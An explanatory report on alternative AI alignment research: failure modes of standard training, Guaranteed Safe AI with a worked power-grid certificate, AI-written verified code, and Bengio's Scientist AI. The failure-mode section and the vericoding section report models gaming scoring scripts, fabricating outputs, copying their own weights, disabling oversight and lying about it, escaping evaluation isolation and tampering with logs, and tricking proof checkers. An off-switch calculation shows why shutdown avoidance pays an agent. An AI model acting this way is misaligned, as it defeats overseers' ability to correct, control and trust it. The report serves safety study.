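# Alternative foundations for AI alignment: new architectures and the search for decision-theory results

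## The standard way of training AI and the failures these programmes try to avoid

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems behave as their developers and users intend. Most of this work takes a system already built in the usual way and tries to correct its behaviour with further training, tests and filters on its output. A smaller body of work takes two other approaches. Some researchers design different kinds of system, in which they hope the familiar failures would not arise. Others look for theorems about how an agent ought to decide, particularly in unusual situations where someone can predict the agent, copy it or read its source code. Both groups are reacting to the way developers train AI now and to what goes wrong with it.

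### The standard recipe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, a mistake is a poor guess about the next word or word fragment. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which continues a text much as a person might.

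Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a scoring process rates the model's outputs and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Training on automatic checks helped to produce the recent "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks rather than just describe them.

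Developers choose the training data and the scoring process, but nobody writes a goal into the network. Its behaviour results from the adjustments made during training. The report acknowledges that developers cannot fully predict or control this behaviour.

### Agents and expected utility

In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world. Companies use the word more loosely, for almost any model with tools. A chess program that picks the move most likely to win is an agent, but a program that only estimates who will win from a given position is not, however accurate its estimates are. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does for every observation it might receive. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy until it scores well.

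The usual theory of how an agent should choose is that it takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is the average of the values of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · v(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and v(o) is the value of that outcome. Suppose an agent has a long calculation to finish. Finishing is worth 100, not finishing is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that an operator switches the agent off before it finishes. If the agent just continues the calculation, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

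### Four failures

A misspecified reward is a score for something other than what the developer wanted. Researchers call the resulting behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, the model must complete a folder of tasks, but the file that should describe one task is empty. According to the prompt, a script will loosely check that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released by Anthropic in 2025, found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, opened the scoring script, and wrote a summary of the non-existent article in the format that earned the points.

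Every frontier model in their comparison gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. To test whether reinforcement learning (RL) was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before RL training for reasoning and one from after it. In each pair, the later model gamed the specification between 32% and 170% more often. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, roughly as expected if RL training causes the gaming, since much of that training consists of coding problems. Some of the gap is probably due to ability, because the earlier models often made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have anything to exploit. Telling a model not to exploit the environment, or giving it a way to quit an impossible task, cut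 the rate substantially but not to zero.

Those were mostly models from 2025. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) later tested coding models on hard, unseen problems in an environment hardened against shortcuts. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix, and these attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The researchers interpret this as a habit the models learned in training environments that leaked answers and kept even where nothing leaked. The test left out OpenAI's GPT series for technical reasons.

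A system can learn the wrong goal even when the score is correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens when the learned goal fits the training but differs from the intended one in new situations. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

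Probability theory explains why no amount of the same training would have helped. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose there are two hypotheses about what earns the reward, "reach the coin" with a prior of 0.3 and "reach the right-hand end" with a prior of 0.7. Both predict the same rewards whenever the coin is at the end, so after ten thousand such levels the posterior is still 0.3 and 0.7. If the reward then arrives at a coin in the middle of a level, and the first hypothesis gave that a probability of 1 and the second only 0.01, the posterior for the coin becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 98%. The CoinRun agent did not do this arithmetic, but for any learner, when the data cannot separate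 two goals, something else decides between them. In CoinRun, "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

More varied training does help. When researchers repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove, while the developer of a general-purpose model does not have a list of all the coincidences in its training data.

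The third failure comes from agents that pursue their goals too well. An instrumental subgoal is an aim, such as avoiding shutdown, that is useful for almost any final goal. If the agent with the long calculation can disable its off switch, and doing so reduces its payoff by 5, it will finish for certain and get 100 − 5 = 95, which beats the expected 80 from leaving the switch on. In general, if finishing is worth V, the chance of interruption is p and disabling the switch reduces the payoff by c, disabling it is better when V − c > (1 − p)V, which simplifies to c < pV. The inequality does not include what the job is, which is why theorists expect the same few subgoals from agents with very different goals.

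The argument assumes that the agent chooses by expected utility, can reach the switch and values nothing except the job. A designer could add a penalty for touching the switch, but the penalty would also have to cover talking the operator out of using it, or starting a second copy elsewhere, which brings back the problem of the misspecified reward. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest that the same behaviour could also arise without any calculation. People write about wanting to survive, and a network that learns to imitate their writing may pick up that drive. The paper presents this as plausible rather than proven. Direct evidence is still limited. In at least one laboratory study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model copied to a new server what the experimenters had presented as its own code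 and weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned).

The last of the four failures is deceiving overseers. When a person or program judges a system's outputs, the system can also get a high score by misleading the judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a mild example, in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right without making those answers right more often. In a starker example, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

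Both of those were laboratory exercises, but in July 2026 a case occurred on real computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked together for days on ways to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The episode is fairly good evidence that models can now mislead an overseer without a researcher setting up the situation, though it is poor evidence about what ordinary customers would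 encounter, because the models were running with reduced safeguards.

### Two responses

Most developers respond to such failures by adjusting the model they have. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey whose compilers say they spent about two hours on each entry, calls this approach iterative alignment. It lists assumptions the approach seems to make, including that models do not develop hidden goals of their own, that deception is hard without practice, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If those assumptions hold, adjusting existing models may be enough, but the programmes in this report are for people who doubt that it is.

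One response is to change what developers build to remove the cause of a failure. Each premise of the inequality c < pV is a possible place to intervene. In Guaranteed Safe AI, a separate component blocks any action that lacks a proof of safety, which keeps the system from reaching the switch. Scientist AI would be a pure predictor that does not choose its answers for their effects, and so has no V to protect. In assistance games, the agent is unsure what people value, and it learns something about V when a person reaches for the switch. Quantilizers choose at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. Agents with incomplete preferences do not rank certain outcomes against each other, such as an early and a late shutdown. Yann LeCun's objective-driven design and the research on brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) address the source of V by trying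 to build the right drives into the system from the start.

The other response is to ask what correct decision-making is. The off-switch calculation took P(o | a) as given, which is normally harmless. But if somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and arranged the outcomes accordingly, P(o | a) could mean either the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent does a, or the probability that doing a would bring the outcome about. These probabilities can differ enough to favour opposite actions, and Newcomb's problem is the classic case. Related puzzles concern how programs that can read each other's code should deal with one another, and how an agent could justifiably trust a successor that reasons as it does. The learning-theoretic agenda starts at a more basic level and tries to rebuild the mathematics of learning agents, including the part that assumes, for convenience,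 that the true environment is among the learner's initial hypotheses.

The argument for this work is that designers need to define good decision-making before they can check whether a system has it. Arb Research describes a plan to first understand agents and optimisation rigorously, then find out what is impossible and what is necessary for an aligned system, and eventually design architectures that remain safe when they reflect on themselves and change. A correct theorem can still be only an early step towards such architectures.

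### Four questions for judging a programme

Whether the safety property follows from the design and its assumptions is a matter of proof, or at least careful argument, and one can ask this before building anything. It also matters which property is in question. For example, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but state that the bound does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes due to lack of data.

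The conclusion of a valid proof can be wrong only if an assumption is false, so the assumptions need to be checked. In CoinRun, an agent could score perfectly in training while pursuing the wrong goal, and moving the coin revealed the difference. There is no equally simple test for an assumption such as "this specification covers every serious harm". Testing has also become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish between evaluations and real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

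One test of an alternative design is whether developers can build a version capable enough to be useful. The bar is high, because by late 2025 systems trained the standard way were writing software and solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. A small prototype is some evidence that a design can meet it, but many ideas work in a toy world and then turn out to need more computing power than anyone has. For a theorem, the test is whether some algorithm that satisfies its conditions could run with the computing power available.

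A safe design does little good if developers all keep using a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the pressure on companies to cut back safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop, because they expect lasting advantages from moving early. A company with competitors would therefore find it hard to adopt an architecture that requires abandoning the current training method. It could more easily adopt a component that it can add to its existing models, or a result in decision theory, provided somebody can show how to apply that result to a neural network.

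## Guaranteed Safe AI: letting a system act only with a proof

Guaranteed Safe AI uses a guardrail that blocks any action without a proof of safety. Developers could, at least in principle, add this guardrail to the models they already have, even if the underlying networks remain opaque. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, gave the approach its name. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who also lead programmes of their own.

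The paper starts by arguing that testing can reveal dangerous outputs, but that testers who find none may just have asked the wrong questions. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its precautions within a day. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a theory that let them calculate how much load a bridge could bear.

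### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The calculation for an AI system needs three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

A rule such as "never print this password" can be checked from the system's output alone, without a world model. "Never cause a blackout" concerns the output's effects, so checking it requires a world model that describes how a command to a power station changes the grid.

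Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then to models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything people want. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the scale for verifiers. Strong guarantees begin with verifiers that can measure how much they have not yet covered, and the next grade up is verifiers that give a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

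Nobody has to understand the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is mechanical, and the checking program can be a few hundred lines long. So an untrusted AI can search for the proof, as long as people trust the checker.

For the specification, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example that compares two versions of events:

P(someone suffers harm with the AI in control, and would not have if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

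The second half of the definition keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway. It also means that a controller that could have prevented a blackout but didn't has harmed nobody. Defining harm this way is a value judgment, and the verifier would enforce the definition whether or not it is right.

### One action on a small power grid

In an invented example, a power grid blacks out if its reserve, measured in blocks of spare generating capacity, reaches zero. An AI manages the reserve to save money, and a simple backup controller can take over at any time. In the world model, when the backup is in charge, every ten minutes the reserve either rises by one block, with probability 0.9, or falls by one, with probability 0.1. The specification requires that, after any action the AI takes, the backup can keep the chance of a blackout below 10⁻⁴.

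The reserve now stands at six blocks. The AI proposes to switch off an expensive generator, which would leave five, and attaches a certificate. This is a function V that assigns a number to each level of the reserve and meets three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every level x.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 wherever the state is unsafe, here at x = 0.
3. From any safe level, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than its value now.

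If all three conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V. If we ran the grid many times and froze each run when it blacked out, the third condition would keep the average of V across all the runs from rising above its starting value. V is at least 1 in every run that has blacked out and at least 0 in the others, so if 2% of the runs had blacked out, the average would be at least 0.02. The proportion of blackouts therefore cannot exceed the starting value of V. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and engineers use closely related functions called barrier certificates.

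For this grid, V(x) = (1/9)ˣ works. It is never negative, it equals 1 at zero, and its expected value after one step is

0.9 × (1/9)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/9)ˣ × (0.1 + 0.9) = (1/9)ˣ

which is exactly its present value. With five blocks left, V is about 0.000017, or one in 59,000, so the guardrail lets the command through. Had the AI proposed to switch off two generators, leaving four blocks, V would have been about 0.00015, and the guardrail would have refused.

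If an action is refused or the check runs out of time, the backup takes control. This is safe because the previous check established that the backup could cope from the present state, and each approval establishes the same for the next state. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model. If the reserve began to fall twice as often as predicted, the monitor would hand control to the backup before anyone relied on the proof again.

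The bound covers only one action followed by backup control, so an AI that ran the reserve down to five blocks every evening would take the risk again each time. Over a year the bound would be 365 × 0.000017, or about 0.6%, which is far above the limit for a single action. The model also omits the ceiling that a real grid would have on its reserve. With a ceiling of ten blocks, the third condition fails at the top, where the reserve can only stay level or fall, and over unlimited time a blackout becomes certain. But the expected rise in V there is tiny and adds at most 0.000012 to the bound over a year, so the chance of a blackout during a year of backup control, starting from five blocks, is still below 0.00003. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for fixed periods because a shorter horizon is easier to verify.

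### Checking the output and checking the AI

The guardrail's proof in this example covered only a single command, not the network that issued it. The arithmetic would have been the same if the network had a strange goal or was trying to cause a blackout. The main attraction of verifying outputs is that nobody needs to find out what goals the AI has.

Verifying the AI itself is a larger task, because one would have to express the whole network in the modelling language and prove that its commands are acceptable in every state it could meet. Under Dalrymple's 2024 plan, engineers could train a network into a form that is easier to verify, or include a verifier fast enough to run before each action. Even a proof about the whole network would cover only its behaviour within the modelled grid, not in other jobs.

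Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model is easier to make legible than the AI is, so they would rather build a readable model of the environment than extract a readable policy from the network. Their example is chess, where the rules fit on a page but nobody can write down how to play well in the same space. They concede that which is easier will depend on the domain.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

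The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, which has £59m from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple. When ARIA presented the plan publicly in April 2024, The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that the agency was aiming for the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

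The programme's word for the guardrail was "gatekeeper". Frontier models would help scientists write the world models and specifications. They would also search for the proofs and supply the network that would become the controller. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

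The programme was based on a strategic argument. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, the leading players would do better by agreeing to wait than by racing if AI used only behind gatekeepers could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI and make the world safe against rogue systems in under 15 years. The programme was supposed to supply the evidence that would make such an agreement thinkable.

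The plan began to change in November 2025, when ARIA called off its selection of a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part. It had set aside £18m for this work, and applications were about to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant, because ordinary models would soon have most of the required abilities.

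ARIA then also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems, for a reason that is more troubling for the original idea. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through something safer than a general-purpose chat interface. This depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers falsified. Few people will wait for a powerful model behind a gatekeeper if they can already rent one directly.

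Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded him as director. In version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, Ammann moves the £18m into open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient. The first plan required a proof before an AI could act, whereas in the new plan proofs are mainly something AI produces for software that has to withstand attack, including by other AI systems.

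Security software suits this purpose partly because a program is already a mathematical object, so it can be modelled more accurately than a power grid. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. It put formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. The obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs, which rises steeply with the size of the system. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the links between power stations, water systems and air-traffic control, many of which now run over the public internet instead of dedicated wires.

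The new tools are still meant for use on physical systems eventually. One can write down V by hand for a reserve that moves one block at a time, but nobody could do so for a neural network that controls a real grid. Ammann plans to train another network as the certificate and then check it, which should be much easier than finding it.

There is little to judge the programme by yet. Its first cybersecurity call closed in July 2026, and ARIA had not yet named the winners when it opened a second. According to the later edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams will work in eight-week cycles and a separate group will attack each verified system. This is a good arrangement because attackers can target a proof's assumptions. The earlier work on physical applications was mostly preparation. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models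 of the processes they described. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Can AI write the proofs?

The revised plan depends on AI being able to produce verified software in quantity. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Vericoding is their word for giving a language model a formal specification and having it write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires that the answer contain only zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs.

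The researchers collected 12,504 specifications in three languages, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) leave much of the proving to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author builds the proof step by step. The researchers tested nine models, normally giving each five attempts at a task and showing it the checker's error messages after each failure.

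| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the right-hand column, but no single model achieved them. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptographic software needs, all nine models together solved under 5% in Verus, even with ten attempts. These models date from 2025, though, and progress had been fast. On an older test, in which the program already exists and the model only has to add what the checker needs to verify it, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. Current systems very probably do better at vericoding too.

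Newer work is also moving towards realistic conditions. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses the vericoding benchmark as its main broad test and adds Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase. Maintaining proofs in a large project is closer to what ARIA's teams will need than solving separate exercises.

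The benchmark also exposed weaknesses in specifications. Some models tried to cheat, for instance by inserting a command that tells the checker to assume what it should prove. The researchers blocked these tricks automatically, but they could not block a valid proof that a program met a flawed specification. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% had specifications too weak to capture the intended task, and another 15% had specifications that had been mistranslated from another language. In such cases, a model could submit a trivial program with a valid proof. As Dalrymple argued in the ARIA interview, a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests because a proof must cover every case, but using proofs moves the opportunity for specification gaming from the tests to the specification.

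### Guardrails for language-model agents

Other researchers have tried putting a checker between a language model and the actions it plans. SafePlanBench, a project led by Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan, was meant to measure how well this works. Martinez Suñé described it in *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark* on Manifund, a site for small research grants. A language model would translate instructions into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, and a conventional planning program would then search for a plan that broke no safety rules. The benchmark would generate problems of adjustable difficulty, such as having a robot carry objects between rooms.

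Preliminary experiments suggested that the method kept plans safe even when somebody tampered with the input. The project later became part of work funded by an ARIA seed grant, and its focus shifted away from SafePlanBench before the benchmark had produced the large comparison he had planned. The project instead produced a method for generating certificates, of the same kind as V in the grid example, for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

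In *VerAct*, Nguyen tests a system in which a language model proposes actions and an ordinary program checks them against rules, such as a maximum dose of medicine. Over 28,080 trials with four language models, the system completed 80.1% of its tasks and never broke a rule. Perfect safety is nearly guaranteed if the checker enforces the same rules that the experiment counts, and a checker can always achieve it by refusing every action, so the completion rate is the more interesting result. When language models checked their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic mistakes.

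*Guardian Angels in the Wild* describes a similar arrangement for everyday tasks in more complicated surroundings, where a simulator checks the whole plan before any of it is carried out. Frontier models did well on easy and medium tasks but much worse on hard ones involving several devices. A language model that graded the plans agreed with human graders on the easy tasks but overrated plans for the hard, dangerous ones, which is a reason to prefer a real checker where one exists. In all these experiments, though, somebody had already written down the rules and a complete description of the small world they applied to.

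### What a proof leaves out

The most obvious objection is that the proof applies only to the model, which may not match the world. Suppose the reserve on the invented grid actually falls with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The chance of a blackout from five blocks is then (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit and nearly sixty times the figure the guardrail accepted, even though every line of the proof is correct.

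Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. One can give the verifier a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for the probability of a fall and require a certificate that works for the whole range, which means reasoning with a set of probabilities instead of one. For the grid, V(x) = (1/4)ˣ is such a certificate. The guardrail would then require seven blocks instead of five, which makes the grid more expensive. But if the model only allows the reserve to move one block at a time, no range for that probability would cover a storm that removes four blocks at once.

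Their paper also gives a simple way to discount a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, confidence in a proof over n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 52,560 ten-minute steps, so even if ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 95%. That leaves up to about a 5% chance that the model is wrong at some point in the year, which is far larger than a proven limit of 10⁻⁴. To justify 99.99% confidence over the year, ε would have to be about two in a billion, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could establish that for a real grid.

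The reply that I find strongest in the paper's favour is comparative.

Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be false. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, so a regulator can read and dispute them. This is an advantage over testing, whose assumptions are usually implicit, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware.

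Some systems may be impossible to model, either because small disturbances grow unpredictably or because they contain people. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is predictable enough for a good model. This shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps hidden inside the AI, but a guardrail needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and readable, and suggest allowing for a set of things that a person might do. If the set is wide, few of the AI's actions will be safe against all of it, and the guardrail will block much useful work. Bengio's Scientist AI would be less rigorous, using a trained predictor to estimate the risk.

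Harm to people is also difficult to specify. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict what each reader will do with each answer. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, would be open to specification gaming. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other safety approaches also need a statement of the goal, and that AI could help by criticising proposed specifications or finding cases where two of them conflict.

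They also list uses that avoid the problem, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. These guarantees cover narrow properties of particular machines, and they could be valuable even without a general definition of harm. ARIA's turn to security software follows the same logic.

As AI does more of the proving, people have to shift their attention to the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann wants tools that expose hidden assumptions and awkward cases. AI agents would also help draft the specifications. She lists as an open question how far the programme's benefits depend on the agents being aligned and reliable. The checker will catch a false proof from an unreliable agent, but only a person who understands the system is likely to notice that the agent has left something out of the specification.

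## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

A guardrail that works by proof needs a world model that people can read, and nobody knows how to write one that covers human behaviour. Scientist AI is a plan to instead train a neural network to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Ordinary code would block the action if the estimate was too high. This only works if the network doesn't distort its estimates to serve a goal, so most of the plan is about how to train a predictor that has no goals.

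The forerunner of Scientist AI is the oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Much of the older work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligent machine that had already been built. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to control the training instead, so that the system never acquires preferences about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with twelve co-authors, proposes this approach. It warns that the race to build general-purpose agents could end in an irreversible loss of human control, and traces the danger to current training methods. Bengio then founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that launched in June 2025, to build such a system. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin".

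*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the range of actions open to a system. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. A chess engine has a goal in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns how often each label is correct has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one label double weight.

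The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the most detailed version of the design. Its pipeline rewrites the training data, trains a network called the Predictor on the result, and puts the Predictor behind a guardrail.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

A network that imitates human writing can pick up the writers' errors as well as their drives. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites each item of training data so that it is true. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements appear as plain facts. Everything else, including most claims in scientific papers, is attributed to a named source.

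The Predictor then has to explain why the source made the claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. Suppose a drug has a 50% prior chance of working. Its manufacturer would announce success with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.8 if it does not, so the announcement only raises the chance to 54%. An independent laboratory would report success with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.05 if it does not. If both report success, the odds that the drug works are (0.95 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.05) = 19 to 1, or a 95% chance. A thousand websites that copy the press release add no evidence, because they would have copied it whether or not the drug works. A network trained only to imitate text would become more likely to repeat the claim after training on those copies.

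Whenever a record contains a claim, the explanations considered must include "the claim is true." This gives the Predictor practice with the factual form even in fields with few verified facts. Users ask their questions in that form to get the Predictor's own estimate rather than what a person would probably write.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but do not provide an algorithm. Somebody still has to build a program that can read a large part of the internet and decide, record by record, what counts as a measurement. They expect rare mistakes and recommend caution when the data look doubtful, but they do not rule out an attack on the sorting program. They also do not promise that the Predictor would find the truth about contested moral questions, even if there is one.

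### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is a neural network Q that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

D is the fixed, contextualized dataset, and the prior behind P favours simple causal explanations. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so training reduces a loss that measures how far the Predictor is from it. The loss would reach zero only if the two agreed on every question. Training starts from random weights because a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people.

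For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assign probabilities to. If the question is whether a bridge will be closed on Monday, the Explainer might propose "inspectors found a crack". Suppose the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to that statement, and the probability of closure is 0.9 if they found a crack and 0.2 if they didn't. The combined answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In practice the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. People could read the statements as the reasons for the answer.

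Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor, which judges the statements, has to be neutral, much as a court can hear a biased lawyer and still reach a fair verdict. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the Explainer's choice of intermediate statements would not affect the answer. But a real network's probabilities will not be perfectly consistent, so a biased Explainer could shift the answer by choosing which statements to raise. Training penalises these inconsistencies, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

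### Withholding an answer

Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event H twice, once assuming that the system releases the answer and once assuming that it withholds it. The guardrail compares the log-odds:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ, the increase in the log-odds of harm, reaches a threshold α. This rule can block a tiny increase in the chance of a rare disaster but allow a much larger increase when harm is already likely. Suppose α is 0.1. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% has a Δ of 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it. It would also block an answer that raised the chance from one in a million to two in a million. But an answer that raised it from 40% to 42% would have a Δ of only 0.08 and would get through, although it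 adds far more risk.

Small increases can also accumulate. If a hundred answers each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm and the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of e⁹, about 8,000, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. They have to assume that a perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail would stay below this limit, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee it.

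The rule also relies on silence being safe. In a hospital, withholding a warning could be the dangerous choice, so the designers would need a different cautious default.

### Consequence invariance

Imagine that depositors read a Predictor's forecasts about their bank. If it publishes a 10% chance of failure, few people withdraw their money and the bank does have a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, there is a run and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error of an accurate forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. If training rewarded low error measured after publication, it would favour a Predictor that publishes 99% and causes the run, even if nobody had told it to harm banks.

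Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. It requires that training never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers do to the world. This forbids the usual reinforcement learning for agents, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its actions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, since approval is an effect of the answer on its reader. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor by comparing how their published forecasts turned out, or reward the Predictor for the consequences it expects its answers to have.

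Developers may still train the Predictor to answer questions about consequences, as long as they score its answers against fixed data. They may also record what happened after a forecast and add it to the dataset for a later training run. The ban concerns what the reward depends on, so rewarding correct answers to a fixed set of mathematics problems appears to be allowed. This training would stop being harmless if the model could edit the scoring script, because it could then earn points by changing the world.

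Bengio and colleagues do not want the results of deployment to influence the selection of future Predictors. Commercial developers might struggle to follow this rule, because companies normally drop products that disappoint customers and build more of those that sell.

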